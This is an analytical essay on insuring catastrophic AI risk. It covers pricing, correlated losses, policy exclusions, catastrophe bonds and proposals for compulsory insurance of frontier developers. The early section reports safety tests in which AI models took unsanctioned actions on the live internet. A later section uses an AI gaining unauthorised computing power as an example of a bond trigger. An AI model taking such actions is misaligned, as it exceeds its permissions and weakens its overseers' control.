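House fires are easy to insure. An insurer that covers 100,000 homes can estimate from past claims how many will burn next year. Losses are mostly independent because one fire rarely spreads to many other homes, and the cost of rebuilding limits each claim. Moral hazard is also limited, since few people become careless about fire because they have a policy.

Insurers cannot estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past claims. Even if the risk stayed constant, they would need about 600 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the yearly chance was below 0.5%. The risk is also changing quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of task an AI agent can complete without help doubles about every four months. The AIUC, which sells AI insurance, led this work, and contributors include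 employees of insurers, brokers, Anthropic and OpenAI.

Smaller incidents provide some information about catastrophic risk. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety tests. But nobody knows how to convert that 8% rate into the probability of a $10 billion loss. The AIUC estimates that incidents per unit of AI use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, because use grew much faster than reported incidents. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy to support strong conclusions. They also think the worst incidents are becoming more harmful, so the risk of catastrophe could rise even as the incident rate falls.

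AI losses are correlated because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford for one provider's mistake to cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

An insurer can limit what it pays under one policy more easily than what it pays across all of them. The same AI failure could lead to claims under cyber, product liability and professional liability policies, most of which do not mention AI. The size of an ordinary claim is also hard to predict. CSIS gives examples ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

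To limit moral hazard, an insurer has to check whether the developer is still taking care. Tests can reveal some differences in care between developers. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from models of similar ability, the results varied greatly, apparently because some developers had better safeguards. But insurers can only test models they can use, and in June 2026 the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that insurers could not evaluate frontier models properly, partly because developers restrict access to the most dangerous ones.

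In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether a risk is insurable, which the industry still uses. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied them to generative AI in October 2025. Generative AI failed three criteria, raised significant problems on five and met one. Two of the failures were on the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information about the customer. CSIS is inconsistent about the third, naming the average size of a loss in one place and the frequency of losses in another. The assessment included mundane harms such as copyright infringement, so catastrophic risk would presumably score worse.

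### The cost of capital

Suppose a developer wants a $10 billion policy against a catastrophe that has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and would use up the whole policy. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If the insurer has no other business over which to spread the risk, it needs the full $10 billion available at all times. Investors who supply that money could lose all of it, so they might want 8% a year on top of what it earns in safe bonds. That adds $800 million:

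premium = *pL* + *rK*

Here *p* is the yearly chance of the loss, *L* is its size, *K* is the capital the insurer holds and *r* is the extra return that investors want. The premium, excluding the insurer's expenses, is $850 million, or 17 times the expected loss. This multiple is larger for rarer events.

| Yearly chance of a $10 billion loss | Expected loss | Cost of capital | Premium | Premium as a multiple of expected loss |
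|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 million | $800 million | $1.3 billion | 2.6 |
| 0.5% | $50 million | $800 million | $850 million | 17 |
| 0.05% | $5 million | $800 million | $805 million | 161 |

Diversification would make the same amount of cover much cheaper. An insurer could sell 100 policies of $100 million each, against unrelated events that each have a 0.5% yearly chance. Its expected loss is still $50 million, but the chance of more than four claims in one year is only about 1 in 6,000, so it might hold $400 million of capital instead of $10 billion. At 8%, that capital costs $32 million, so the premiums would total $82 million instead of $850 million. But if all 100 customers relied on the same AI model, one flaw could lead to 100 claims, and the insurer would need the $10 billion again.

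A real policy would probably cost less than $850 million, because a large reinsurer also covers hurricanes and earthquakes. The same capital can support all of these risks, since they are unlikely to cause huge losses in the same year. The saving is smaller for AI than for another type of natural disaster, because an AI catastrophe could produce claims under many of the reinsurer's other policies and reduce the value of the shares and bonds it owns.

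An insurer could also charge less by holding too little capital. European rules require insurers to hold enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. A loss with a 0.4% yearly chance is rarer than that and can fall outside the test. An insurer could therefore collect premiums for decades, then go bankrupt when the catastrophe came and be as judgment-proof as the developer it insured.

The cost of capital also weakens the reward for safety. A developer that cut its yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.2% would reduce the premium on the undiversified $10 billion policy from $900 million to $820 million. The premium falls by only about 9% for an 80% reduction in risk because the insurer needs the same capital either way.

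### Silent cover and new exclusions

Most insurers that would have to pay for AI losses never decided to cover them. An accounting firm's professional liability policy covers mistakes in its work and may not mention AI. If an AI agent files thousands of incorrect tax returns, the insurer may have to pay even though it never considered this risk when setting the premium. The industry calls this silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026.

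Underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, may also be too optimistic. In a survey of the Lloyd's market, nearly half thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different companies, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many insurers do not know what they are covering.

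Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from these policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, effective January 2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, and that state regulators approved over 80% of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a company could lose cover for a claim merely because the claimant alleged that it had used AI.

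An insurer with approval to exclude AI may choose not to do so. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to add the exclusion it filed. The next round of renewals will show how many insurers add theirs. Insurers may also exclude more, since the Insurance Services Office confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

CSIS illustrates the retreat with a Geneva Association analysis, adapted from work by Aon, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight lines of insurance. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count exaggerates the problem, because companies buy different policies for different losses. If exactly one line covered each risk in full, 98 of the combinations would still be exclusions. More importantly, the analysis finds that some of the risks are not covered by any line. For now, liability policies can cover bodily injury and damage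 to physical property from defective AI.

A policy can also fail to cover AI even if it doesn't explicitly exclude it. Some cyber policies cover the actions of a "user". If such a policy defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover damage by an AI agent that acts on its own. Lawyers may have to settle this after a large loss, when the insurer has the most reason to read the term narrowly.

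### Specialist AI insurance

A few insurers sell policies written for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered one that pays if a system performs worse than an agreed target. For example, a hospital might insure a program that reads X-rays against an error rate above 3%. Armilla covers failures such as inaccurate output and regulatory violations, up to $25 million per customer. The AIUC offers up to $50 million in coverage, and its customers include the voice AI company ElevenLabs. In January 2026, Testudo began covering lawsuits against businesses that use generative AI.

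These policies are useful to a business with a faulty chatbot, but their payouts would be tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe. Some also exclude the customers who most need cover. AXA XL's AI policy covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. This exclusion makes commercial sense because an insurer can inspect a customer's own model more easily than someone else's.

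In China, the state-controlled insurer PICC has piloted policies for generative AI that cover reputational damage and infringement of intellectual property and portrait rights. In March 2026, Chinese government agencies published guidelines that call for more specialised insurance and dedicated reserves for AI and other technologies. The aim is to speed up adoption, and the risks PICC covers are far from catastrophic.

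In a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% wanted cover for AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. Lack of demand is therefore not the main obstacle. The extra premium could support policies for ordinary AI errors, but 10% on top of an ordinary premium would not pay for the capital behind a catastrophe policy.

### What frontier developers can buy

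OpenAI arranged its $300 million of cover through Aon. Kalinich of Aon, which earns money by arranging such policies, has said that the industry does not yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers. On a $300 million policy, the $3 billion safety programme from the earlier examples would reduce the insurer's expected claims by only $2.4 million a year.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), a prospectus, in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The company warned that individual insurers, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Insurers might also lack the expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports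 in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company's current insurance may not provide "sufficient coverage".

Companies write such warnings broadly because shareholders can sue over a risk that a prospectus left out, so the warning is weak evidence of how much insurers could pay. The prospectus also makes the more concrete disclosure that insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. That settlement resolved a commercial dispute with a known price, and the loss was far smaller than those a catastrophe would cause.

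Sellers also reports that insurance for Anthropic's directors and officers is becoming more expensive. The company's uncapped indemnities could cost more than any insurance policy will pay. If Anthropic had $300 million of cover for a customer's claims and owed the customer $2 billion, it would have to pay the other $1.7 billion itself.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, more than 400 times OpenAI's reported insurance cover. The company would have little financial reason to pay $850 million a year for a $10 billion policy when it could pay the $10 billion itself. But it needs most of its money for other things. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so its cash may be gone by the time victims win a case.

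OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A developer could set aside $2 billion in a captive to pay claims up to that amount. The captive can also give the developer access to reinsurers, but the $2 billion is the developer's own money. Unless a reinsurer takes on part of the risk, no outsider has a financial reason to check the developer's safety work.

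### Building a tower of cover

Trout and colleagues think that businesses which build or use AI agents could buy cover with limits in the billions by 2030. Insurers would first have to share incident data, agree on standard policy terms, test customers' systems regularly and model what would happen if a major AI provider failed. Test results would partly replace the missing claims data. The AIUC would benefit from such a market, but it is right that insurers need to measure a risk before they can price it.

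The best precedent offered for sharing data comes from anaesthesia. In the 1980s American anaesthetists began studying malpractice insurers' closed claims and used the findings to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted them paid 15–25% less for insurance. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better monitoring equipment also contributed. Pooled data could help AI insurers in the same way with common failures such as deleted databases. It would help much less with catastrophes, because anaesthetists had thousands of injuries to study and catastrophes are too rare to supply that many cases.

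One of the proposals would make catastrophe cover scarcer. Insurers would exclude losses that arise from failures of the companies supplying the underlying models, to protect themselves from thousands of simultaneous claims. A hospital could insure against its own badly configured AI agent but not against a defect in the model. This exclusion may be necessary to make ordinary cover affordable, but it would leave the largest losses with the model's developer, the customers and the victims.

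For those losses, Trout and colleagues sketch layers of cover like those in the shipping clubs' reinsurance. Ordinary insurers would provide the first layer, and a mutual owned by frontier developers, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop might also contribute. They give no fixed amounts, so the table uses invented ones to show who would pay for a $30 billion catastrophe.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount paid |
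|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | The developer responsible | $1 billion |
| $1 billion to $3 billion | Ordinary insurers | $2 billion |
| $3 billion to $13 billion | The developers' mutual | $10 billion |
| $13 billion to $15 billion | Investors in catastrophe bonds | $2 billion |
| Above $15 billion | Government | $15 billion |

In this example, developers provide $11 billion of the $15 billion in private money. The mutual adds outside money only if it buys reinsurance. A tower divides a loss into layers that suit different investors, but somebody still has to supply the capital for each layer.

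Trout and colleagues expect private markets to provide limited cover for catastrophes of up to about $50 billion, and almost none above that. This figure is a judgement about the market, not a calculated limit, and it refers to losses from the whole event rather than one company's policy. The faulty CrowdStrike update that disabled computers around the world in 2024 fell below it, with American losses in the tens of billions. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were well above it, at roughly $150 billion in 2026 dollars.

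### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from investors outside the insurance industry. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers issue them as well.

Suppose investors buy a $100 million catastrophe bond from a separate company, which keeps the money in safe assets. The AI developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. If no catastrophe happens before the bond expires, the investors get their $100 million back. If one does, the money goes towards the damage. Because the money is set aside in advance, victims do not depend on an insurer staying solvent.

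The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want four to six times that amount on top. The coupon would then be:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article forecasts a market of $3 billion to $5 billion within years if governments require the bonds or investors gain confidence. Both the 2% and the developers' budget are guesses. Even if they are right, the first bonds would give all five companies together little more cover than OpenAI already has.

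The bond's terms must also state what counts as a catastrophe. Payment could depend on a court's award of damages, which would be accurate but could lock up investors' money for years. It could instead follow automatically from a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of computing power. This would be faster, but the bond might pay for an escape that harmed nobody and not for a biological attack that a criminal had planned with the model. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry exceed a certain total. The article suggests combining these methods, for example by setting the money aside after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

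Developers with better scores on an independent safety index would pay a lower coupon. On a $100 million bond, cutting the coupon from 14% to 10% would save $4 million a year. That might persuade a developer to hire a few more safety researchers, but it would not pay for a programme costing billions. Before anyone bought the bonds, developers would also have to disclose more about their safety work and submit to outside audits, and these requirements may matter more than the discount.

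Investors like ordinary catastrophe bonds partly because an earthquake in Japan has little effect on most of their other investments. An AI catastrophe would probably cause AI shares to crash, so bondholders who also owned those shares would lose money on both. They could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, but they would demand a higher coupon to cover the cost.

AI Frontiers argues that a failure to sell the bonds would be informative, because it could mean that the risk is greater than developers have assumed. It could also mean that investors do not understand the terms or already own too many AI shares. A successful sale would also be hard to interpret, because a 12% coupon could reflect a 2% expected loss plus a risk premium of five times that loss, or a 1% expected loss plus a premium of eleven times that loss.

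### Asking insurers to price imaginary disasters

The US government already makes insurers estimate losses from terrorist attacks that have not happened. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes the same requirement for severe AI risks.

According to Carpenter's article in AI Frontiers, the terrorism exercises began in 2016 as part of the federal programme that shares the cost of terrorism insurance. Each year the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office describes one imaginary event in detail. The event may include attacks on buildings and cyberattacks on cloud providers and data centres. Insurers then estimate how much they would have to pay.

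The office might ask insurers what they would owe if criminals used a stolen AI model to shut down electricity in three states for ten days. Each insurer would have to check its policies for coverage of lost business, spoiled food, damaged machines and injured patients. An insurer with $6 billion of capital might find that it would owe $4 billion, and that its reinsurance excludes cyberattacks. Regulators could compare the answers and ask why two similar insurers reached very different totals. Insurers would also need to find out which customers depend on which models, information that most do not collect today.

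The exercise would estimate the size of a loss but not its probability. If all insurers together would owe $40 billion, their expected annual loss is $40 million at a 0.1% annual chance and $400 million at a 1% chance. They would still need experts' judgement to choose between those figures. But the size alone would help them decide how much capital to hold, and as the earlier example showed, the cost of holding capital can make up most of the price.

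The results also depend on which disasters officials think of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central problem of estimating catastrophic AI risk, because analysts cannot assign probabilities to events they have not imagined. They warn against inferring future risks only from past experience, and propose systematically generating and refining catastrophic scenarios. This would be better than waiting for claims data, though a published scenario about a biological weapon would have to omit details that could help an attacker.

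Better information might at first lead insurers to cover less AI risk. American law requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their business customers, so they cannot withdraw when an exercise produces an alarming total. No such law exists for AI, so an insurer that discovered $4 billion of silent cover might exclude AI at the next renewal, which would protect the insurer but leave its customers with the loss. Even so, regulators would be better off knowing about the exposure before a catastrophe.

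### Losses that no payment can repair

Insurance cannot pay for human extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate. Insurers also have no direct financial reason to prevent it, since no claims would follow. If a precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by 0.1 percentage points, an insurer covering the full loss saves $10 million a year in expected claims, but it would save nothing from an equal cut in the chance of extinction. Investors in catastrophe bonds likewise have no reason to demand a higher coupon for extinction risk, because nobody would be left to spend the money.

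A smaller disaster could still bankrupt the insurers. Reinsurers worldwide have less than $1 trillion of capital, which they also need for hurricanes, earthquakes and other large losses. If they owed $5 trillion, victims would receive at most a fifth of what they were owed. American states have funds that pay some of a failed insurer's claims. The surviving insurers finance these funds, so the funds can handle one bankruptcy but not the collapse of the whole industry.

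An insurance payment is also worth less when there is little to buy. After an ordinary fire, the owner can use the payment to hire builders and buy timber from places that did not burn. If a cyberattack disabled electricity, transport and banks across a continent for months, payments could not produce the missing food or medicine, and insurers might not be able to send the money.

Insurers can make a disaster worse by withdrawing coverage, even if they stay solvent. After the attacks of September 2001, they stopped covering terrorism, which halted large construction projects and grounded airlines until governments intervened. Trout and colleagues think an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars if insurers withdrew in the same way and businesses abandoned AI. That is a worst case, but hospitals and power companies that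 depended on AI would have trouble giving it up within one renewal season.

Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction. They hope that insurance for smaller disasters with related causes will help prevent extinction too. This could work for precautions, such as stronger containment, that reduce the chance of both a costly break-in and a permanent loss of control. Like Weil's punitive damages, such insurance would do little about a danger that causes no smaller accidents first.

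## Ways to require insurance of frontier developers

A government could forbid frontier developers to train or release their most capable models without insurance. This would create demand for catastrophe cover, which developers have little reason to buy voluntarily. The effect on safety would depend on which events the policy covers, how high its limit is, who inspects the developer and who pays for losses above the limit. Several of the designs below come from Trout, whose employer, the AIUC, could gain from most of them.

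All of these designs except a government indemnity depend on a liability rule. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that if a legal shield or weak enforcement lets developers escape claims, insurance will no longer reflect the risk.

### Which events count

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes special liability and insurance rules for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. A statute might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the thing damaged (such as a power grid). The developer alone would be liable for these events, without proof of fault and up to a cap, and would have to insure that liability. Ordinary law would govern all other events.

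The definition includes near misses. If AI agents did $3 million of damage to one hospital's computers and could easily have shut down a hundred hospitals, that hospital could claim under strict liability. But the developer would dispute how easily the attack could have spread. Tran expects similar disputes over what counts as an AI incident for insurance purposes. A dollar threshold is simpler, but it makes small differences matter too much. If the threshold were $1 billion, a developer could still argue that it had been careful after doing $990 million of damage, but not after doing $1.01 billion.

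The policy also has to specify when the incident must happen or the claim must arrive. An occurrence policy pays for incidents during the policy year, however late the claim arrives. A claims-made policy pays only for claims that arrive while it, or an agreed extension, is in force. Suppose a criminal uses a model in an attack in 2028, the developer goes bankrupt in 2029 and stops paying premiums, and victims sue in 2030. An occurrence policy from 2028 would still pay, but a claims-made policy would probably have lapsed. A legislature that wants cover to survive a developer's bankruptcy would have to require occurrence policies or long extensions of claims-made policies. Insurers would charge more for either, because they would remain exposed to claims for years.

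Victims may also struggle to find the right defendant. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes compulsory pools for companies that sell or use AI agents in finance, recruitment and health care. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would then recover money from any member that had been negligent or broken the pool's rules. The proposal mainly concerns harms such as biased hiring, and each pool would cover only the first $50 million of a claim alone, sharing the rest with the other pools. But paying victims before settling who was to blame would be just as useful after a catastrophe.

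### Many small policies or a few large ones

In the 2025 article on regulation by insurance, Trout compares two ways to write the requirement. The first, broad and shallow, would require many companies that build or use AI to carry about $100 million of cover each, and would let insurers write their usual exclusions. Trout expects specialist insurers to compete for this business, do a little research on the risk, and then wait to learn more from claims. They would almost certainly exclude catastrophes. The largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent, so the law would hardly affect the companies that pose the greatest risk.

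Trout prefers to require insurance only of the few developers at the frontier, with each buying at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, weapons of mass destruction or failures caused by the widespread use of AI agents. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength, such as an A from AM Best, and could not be a captive, meaning an insurer owned by the developer.

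Few insurers would want to cover frontier developers. After talking to some insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At 8%, a $2 billion policy would cost $160 million a year. But Trout expects the market to fail at limits much above $500 million, so a law that required insurance and did nothing else could accidentally stop frontier development.

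The two proponents of insurance disagree about how worrying it would be if developers had to slow down or stop because they could not get insurance. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that if a developer has to slow down because it cannot afford the premium for its practices, the system is working. Trout thinks that halting AI development because no insurance is available would be a hollow victory. These cases differ because a very high price may reflect real danger, while a refusal to sell at any price may only mean that insurers have too little capital or do not understand the technology.

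Trout would make cover available by letting developers form a mutual insurer, under threat of a joint underwriting association if they did not. In such an association, the state makes insurers share a risk that none of them wants to take alone. American states set up these associations for doctors in the 1970s, when many insurers stopped selling malpractice cover. A mutual should cost developers less because it would return any surplus to them. Trout also expects it to spend more on preventing losses, using engineers lent by its members.

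In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), who all work at the AIUC, make the case for a mutual that would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool money for safety research. They argue that lawsuits mostly end in settlements written by lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong. A mutual that had just paid out $1 billion of its members' money would want one. Members might hide information if claimants could obtain the reviews, so a legislature might have to make the reviews confidential, as many American states do for hospitals' reviews of their doctors. Confidentiality would do less harm under strict liability, because victims would not need the reviews to prove carelessness.

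### Choosing the amount

The United States has required insurance for commercial rocket launches since 1988. For each licensed launch, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates a maximum probable loss, the largest loss likely enough to count. The probability threshold for counting a loss is 1 in 10 million for harm to the uninvolved public and 1 in 100,000 for government property and staff involved in the launch.

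Suppose a launch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing at least $5 million of damage to the public, a 1 in 10 million chance of doing at least $80 million, and a 1 in 500 million chance of doing at least $900 million. The company must buy $80 million of insurance. If the damage is $900 million, insurers pay the first $80 million, and the government has agreed to pay the other $820 million, provided Congress appropriates the money. The government's commitment covers up to $1.5 billion above the insurance in 1989 dollars, or about $4 billion today. The company is liable for anything beyond that.

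The required insurance for harm to the public also has a ceiling, which can be written as:

required cover = the smaller of *L<sub>q</sub>* and *C*

Here *L<sub>q</sub>* is the loss at the chosen probability *q*, and *C* is the lesser of $500 million and the most coverage that insurers worldwide will sell at a reasonable price. Limiting *C* to what insurers will sell prevents the requirement from becoming an accidental ban, but it also lets insurers lower the requirement by refusing to sell.

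For AI, the result would depend heavily on the chosen probability. The figures below are invented.

| Damage to outsiders in a year | Chance of at least this much |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% |
| $1 billion | 3% |
| $10 billion | 1% |
| $100 billion | 0.3% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% |

With a threshold of 1%, the developer would need $10 billion of cover. With 0.1%, it would need $1 trillion, which nobody could sell. Insurers planning for their own worst losses often use thresholds of 1% or 0.4% a year. The FAA's threshold for the public, 1 in 10 million, would be useless here because almost any imaginable AI disaster is likelier than that.

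Errors in the estimates matter just as much. If the true chances were a third of those in the table, the 1% threshold would require only $1 billion, a tenth as much. The FAA can calculate where debris from a rocket would fall and how many people live there, but an AI regulator would have no comparable physics to rely on. Even with that advantage, the FAA was still valuing each casualty at $3 million in 2012, as it had since 1988, according to Congress's auditors.

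A ceiling would hide much of this uncertainty. If the law capped the requirement at $20 billion, a 0.1% threshold would make every developer with risks like those in the table buy that full amount. A safer developer would then benefit only through a lower premium.

Weil proposes insurance requirements that, in the words of the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), "scale with potentially dangerous model capabilities". A law might require $100 million for a model that gives criminals no unusual help, $2 billion for one that can break into well-defended networks, and $20 billion for one that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. These tiers would be easier to administer than a list of probabilities, but they would give developers a reason not to discover dangerous abilities, so somebody else would have to run the tests. Trout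 and colleagues suggest that governments could give insurers summary scores, which no private evaluator could produce, from classified tests for weapons and hacking skills.

Capping the required insurance is different from capping liability. Trout (2024) would cap both, and doubts that a liability limit far above $200 billion would make developers more careful. Trout argues that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, so a cap well above what a developer could pay would barely weaken its incentive to take care. But some frontier developers, or their owners, are now worth more than $1 trillion, and a $200 billion cap would sharply reduce what they could lose in court. In the earlier example, a developer needed at least $375 billion at stake before a $3 billion safety programme was worth its cost. The launch rule avoids this problem by limiting the insurance while leaving the company liable for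 the largest losses. An AI insurer could likewise limit its exposure through the policy.

### Paying for the rest

Suppose victims of an AI disaster win $60 billion. The developer has a $2 billion policy and can pay another $25 billion before it runs out of money, which leaves $33 billion unpaid.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making the other frontier developers pay the $33 billion, in proportion to how risky each one is. The proposal is based on the state funds that make surviving insurers pay some of a failed insurer's claims. If the three other developers had risk scores of 50, 30 and 20, they would owe $16.5 billion, $9.9 billion and $6.6 billion.

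Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others and share safety tools with them. If mutual inspections cut the yearly chance of this shortfall by half a percentage point, they would save the three developers $165 million a year in expected payments. That is enough to pay for a large inspection team, but not to persuade a developer to give up a profitable release. Friedman expects developers to form mutuals to insure this new liability, perhaps with more coverage for members that adopt more safety practices.

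The risk scores need more work. Friedman suggests a formula based on factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These factors measure how large a developer is, so a company that doubled its spending on safety would owe the same share as before. Adding audit results would reward care more directly, but developers would then dispute the results.

Friedman also discusses whether a developer should have to go bankrupt before its competitors pay. This would keep moral hazard low, because the developer would lose everything first. But bankruptcy might end useful safety work or let a less careful company buy the developer's technology. The law could instead set a fixed sum above which competitors pay, let an official decide, or treat the competitors' money as a loan the developer must repay. A loan seems best, since it keeps the developer's staff and safety systems in place without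 cancelling its debt. A loan works only if the developer has a profitable future, which is doubtful after a disaster that frightens away its customers.

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of insurance. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would cover recurring, non-catastrophic losses, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. This reverses part of the nuclear arrangement, in which operators share the cost of the worst accidents. Commercial insurers can already handle frequent, moderate losses, so the pool would add more if it covered the losses they avoid. Stetler presents the plan as an alternative to licensing and would enforce safety through eligibility rules for insurance, but those rules amount to a licence if developers cannot operate without insurance.

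The US already reinsures terrorism losses. After a large enough certified attack, each insurer pays a deductible of 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant lines, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $5 billion of such premiums that owed $11 billion would pay $1 billion plus a fifth of the remaining $10 billion, or $3 billion, and the government would pay the other $8 billion. AI Frontiers points out that this leaves insurers with enough at stake to price the risk carefully. Payments under the programme stop at $100 billion a year, though Weil notes that Congress could choose a different figure for AI.

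The government charges insurers nothing in advance for this promise, though it can recover some of the cost later through surcharges on policyholders. Trout and colleagues call the programme a subsidy and report evidence that it has created moral hazard. They would require something in return for an AI backstop, such as premiums, security measures or disclosure. The government would probably rescue victims and important companies after a disaster anyway, so it may as well set its conditions beforehand. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop but introduce it in stages, and says this and its other proposals first require better data on AI incidents.

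Under the government fee on large training runs that Trout proposed in 2024, insurers would not cover the largest losses. Developers could train a new frontier model only if they had taken part in the latest expert survey used to set the fee. Weil and Arnold think a tax on AI risk is impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. Compulsory insurance has the same weakness, but insurers would pay for bad estimates with their own money rather than taxpayers'.

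Some of the fees would pay for safety research through quadratic financing, a formula that favours projects with many supporters:

total funding = (√*c*<sub>1</sub> + √*c*<sub>2</sub> + … )<sup>2</sup>

Each *c* is one developer's contribution. If five developers give $4 million each to research on containment, the project receives (5 × 2)<sup>2</sup>, or $100 million, of which the government pays $80 million. If one developer gives the whole $20 million, the government adds nothing. This directs public money towards research that helps the whole industry. A developer could cheat by splitting its $20 million among five subsidiaries, so the government would have to check who was really paying.

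The table compares the designs. "Developer fails" means that it goes bankrupt before victims collect, and it assumes that the policy remains valid.

| Design | What triggers payment | Who pays first | Who pays above that | Who sets safety conditions | If the developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped strict liability | A critical AI occurrence | Developer's insurer | Developer, up to the cap; possibly government | Insurer | Insurer still pays |
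| Narrow, deep requirement | Liability for a named catastrophe | Mutual or joint association | Developer | Mutual or joint association | Mutual or association still pays; victims may lose the rest |
| Cover that grows with capability | Harm for which the developer is liable | Insurer | Developer; possibly competitors and government | Insurer, with public oversight of extreme risks | Insurer still pays |
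| Shared residual liability | Damages beyond what the developer can pay, or another threshold | Developer and any insurer | Other frontier developers | Developers, by agreement | Other developers pay |
| Three tiers | Losses that the developer must insure | Private insurer | Industry pool for recurring losses; government for extreme ones | Insurers and eligibility rules | The same tiers pay |
| Government indemnity | A disaster too large to insure | Government | Nobody | Government, indirectly through the fee | Government still pays |

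Catastrophe bonds could supplement most of these designs, and AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could make them compulsory. But they are expensive because investors put up all the money in advance, and the bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market, according to Trout and colleagues.

### Insurers or auditors

American developers are about to get outside auditors without an insurance requirement. On 29 September 2026, technology executives and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on AI. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters. Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord puts the companies' own boards in charge of the audits, and that no public authority will receive the reports or punish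 anyone.

Weil compares auditors that developers choose and pay with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop for the agency that would approve their securities. An insurer has more to lose from missing a weakness than an auditor, which may lose only some of its reputation. If the weakness raises the chance of a full payout on a $2 billion policy from 1% to 3% a year, the insurer's expected claims rise by $40 million a year.

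Weil's best historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, the American safety-testing organisation. It began in 1894 with support from fire insurers, who needed to know which electrical equipment could cause fires in the buildings they covered. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and this arrangement still works because buyers want appliances that won't set fire to their own homes. Customers of AI developers have less reason to care about the dangers a model poses to other people.

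But an insurer may tolerate a weakness that an auditor would condemn, raising the premium by $40 million and letting the developer carry on. Its loss is also capped at its $2 billion policy, even if a disaster does $1 trillion of damage. Weil accepts that for the most extreme risks, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones, while keeping some direct public oversight. The insurer could also choose and pay the auditor, who would then answer to a company that loses money when an inspection misses something.

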